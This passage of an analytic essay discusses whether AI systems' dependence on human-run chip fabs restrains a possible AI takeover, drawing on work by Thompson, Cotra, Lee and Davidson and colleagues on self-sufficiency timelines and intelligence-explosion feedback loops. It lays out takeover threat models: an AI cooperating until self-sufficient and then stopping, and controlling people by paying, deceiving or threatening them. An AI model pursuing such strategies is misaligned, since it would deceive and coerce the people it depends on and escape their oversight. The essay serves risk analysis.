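Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that this kind of dependence could restrain even a system that cared nothing for people. He compares such a system to a ruler much stronger than his subjects. A ruler who expects to stay takes only part of what his subjects have, unlike a passing bandit who takes everything, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. Even the strongest ruler cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, so he may have to pay for them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival system, and the AI does not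 care about the future.

Thompson's model concerns human output in general, and it fits chips well because an AI cannot seize next year's chips today. But the restraint he describes is limited, because an AI could rule people the way a ruler taxes his subjects, leaving them alive but without control of their future. People can withhold chips only if they know what is happening and act together. TSMC's engineers fill orders from companies and might not know that an AI system was behind one.

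The restraint would also end once AI could make its own chips. In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots it needs to keep making copies of itself if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy itself. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. A patient system that expected this would have a reason to cooperate until then and stop afterward.

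In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will no longer need humans. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives a median estimate of 50 years and less than a 10 percent chance that it will happen within 20. He thinks robots are still far less dexterous than human hands and far less durable than human bodies. He also doubts that AI would have the necessary know-how. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs.

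Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because automating chip production would be so profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Intel's long struggle to match TSMC supports Lee's view that this knowledge is hard to acquire, but it is weaker evidence that an AI trained inside TSMC's own fabs would find it hard to acquire.

### Could it take control before it was self-sufficient?

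Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work, by paying, deceiving or threatening those people. She guesses that today's AI depends on the labour of tens of millions of people. If robots reduced this to thousands, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee agrees that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks it would need far more than a thousand workers, because mines, forests and telephone lines need people on site.

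An advanced AI system could run many copies of itself on chips already installed. If one copy needed eight H100-equivalents, 1 percent of the world's stock could run about 55,000 copies, and each could handle many tasks at once. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, half the chips would still work after more than seven years, but if their average life were three years, half would be gone after about two. The system would need people to keep power plants and cooling running long before it needed a new fab, so control of the fabs would limit its growth much more than its survival.

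Dependence on fabs is therefore a weak safeguard against a takeover that needs only existing hardware, but a stronger one against a system that needs much more compute than it can get access to. Which case is more likely depends largely on how far AI could improve without new chips.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, design better chips and chipmaking processes, or run robots that build more fabs and more chips. Each improvement would yield more or better AI to work on the next one. Their estimates, which they call very rough, are:

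| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt fabs, and many more to make enough chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
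| Chip production | Building and running fabs, including mining and transport | Years to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Effective compute counts better software as if it were additional hardware. The percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

Whether a loop accelerates depends on its returns. Suppose that each doubling of research effort doubles the quality of the software r times, and that better software supplies proportionally more research effort. In a simple model, each doubling of quality then takes

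2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Davidson and colleagues cite a central estimate of 1.2 for software, at which each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. But the estimate's range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and the process soon stalls. At the high end it takes 39 percent less time.

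Chip production has more predictable returns, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and fabs. Any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1, so Davidson and colleagues think this loop is the most likely to accelerate. They also expect it to start last, because chip production involves a huge variety of physical jobs and robotics has progressed slowly. Software research takes place entirely on computers, where AI companies can collect training data from their own work. The chip production loop also has the longest delays. If each doubling of output took three years, roughly the time to build a fab, growing 100,000-fold would take 50 years. If robots could build a fab in six months, it would take about eight years.

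Automating the work inside existing fabs would achieve much less. Lee asks whether a fab would run much faster without its workers. It probably would not, because TSMC is now short of cleanroom space and will probably run short of EUV machines next. Robots would have to build the cleanrooms, the machines and their parts, including mirrors that only Zeiss can make today. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten these delays as it improves, and a rapid advance in software could shorten them before the production loop began.

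Robots that could do all this would make fabs a much weaker point of control. An occupier of Taiwan would no longer need TSMC's engineers to cooperate. A country with enough energy and raw materials could build its own supply chain without decades of experience, so inspectors might have many more fabs to monitor. An AI system in charge of the robots would no longer need people to make its chips.

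The order of the loops also affects who holds power. According to Davidson and colleagues, an explosion driven by software alone would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. It could happen within months, too fast for a limit on new chips to slow it much. If progress also required better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence through their place in the supply chain. If it required many more fabs, power would spread further, and countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would have a better chance of catching up.
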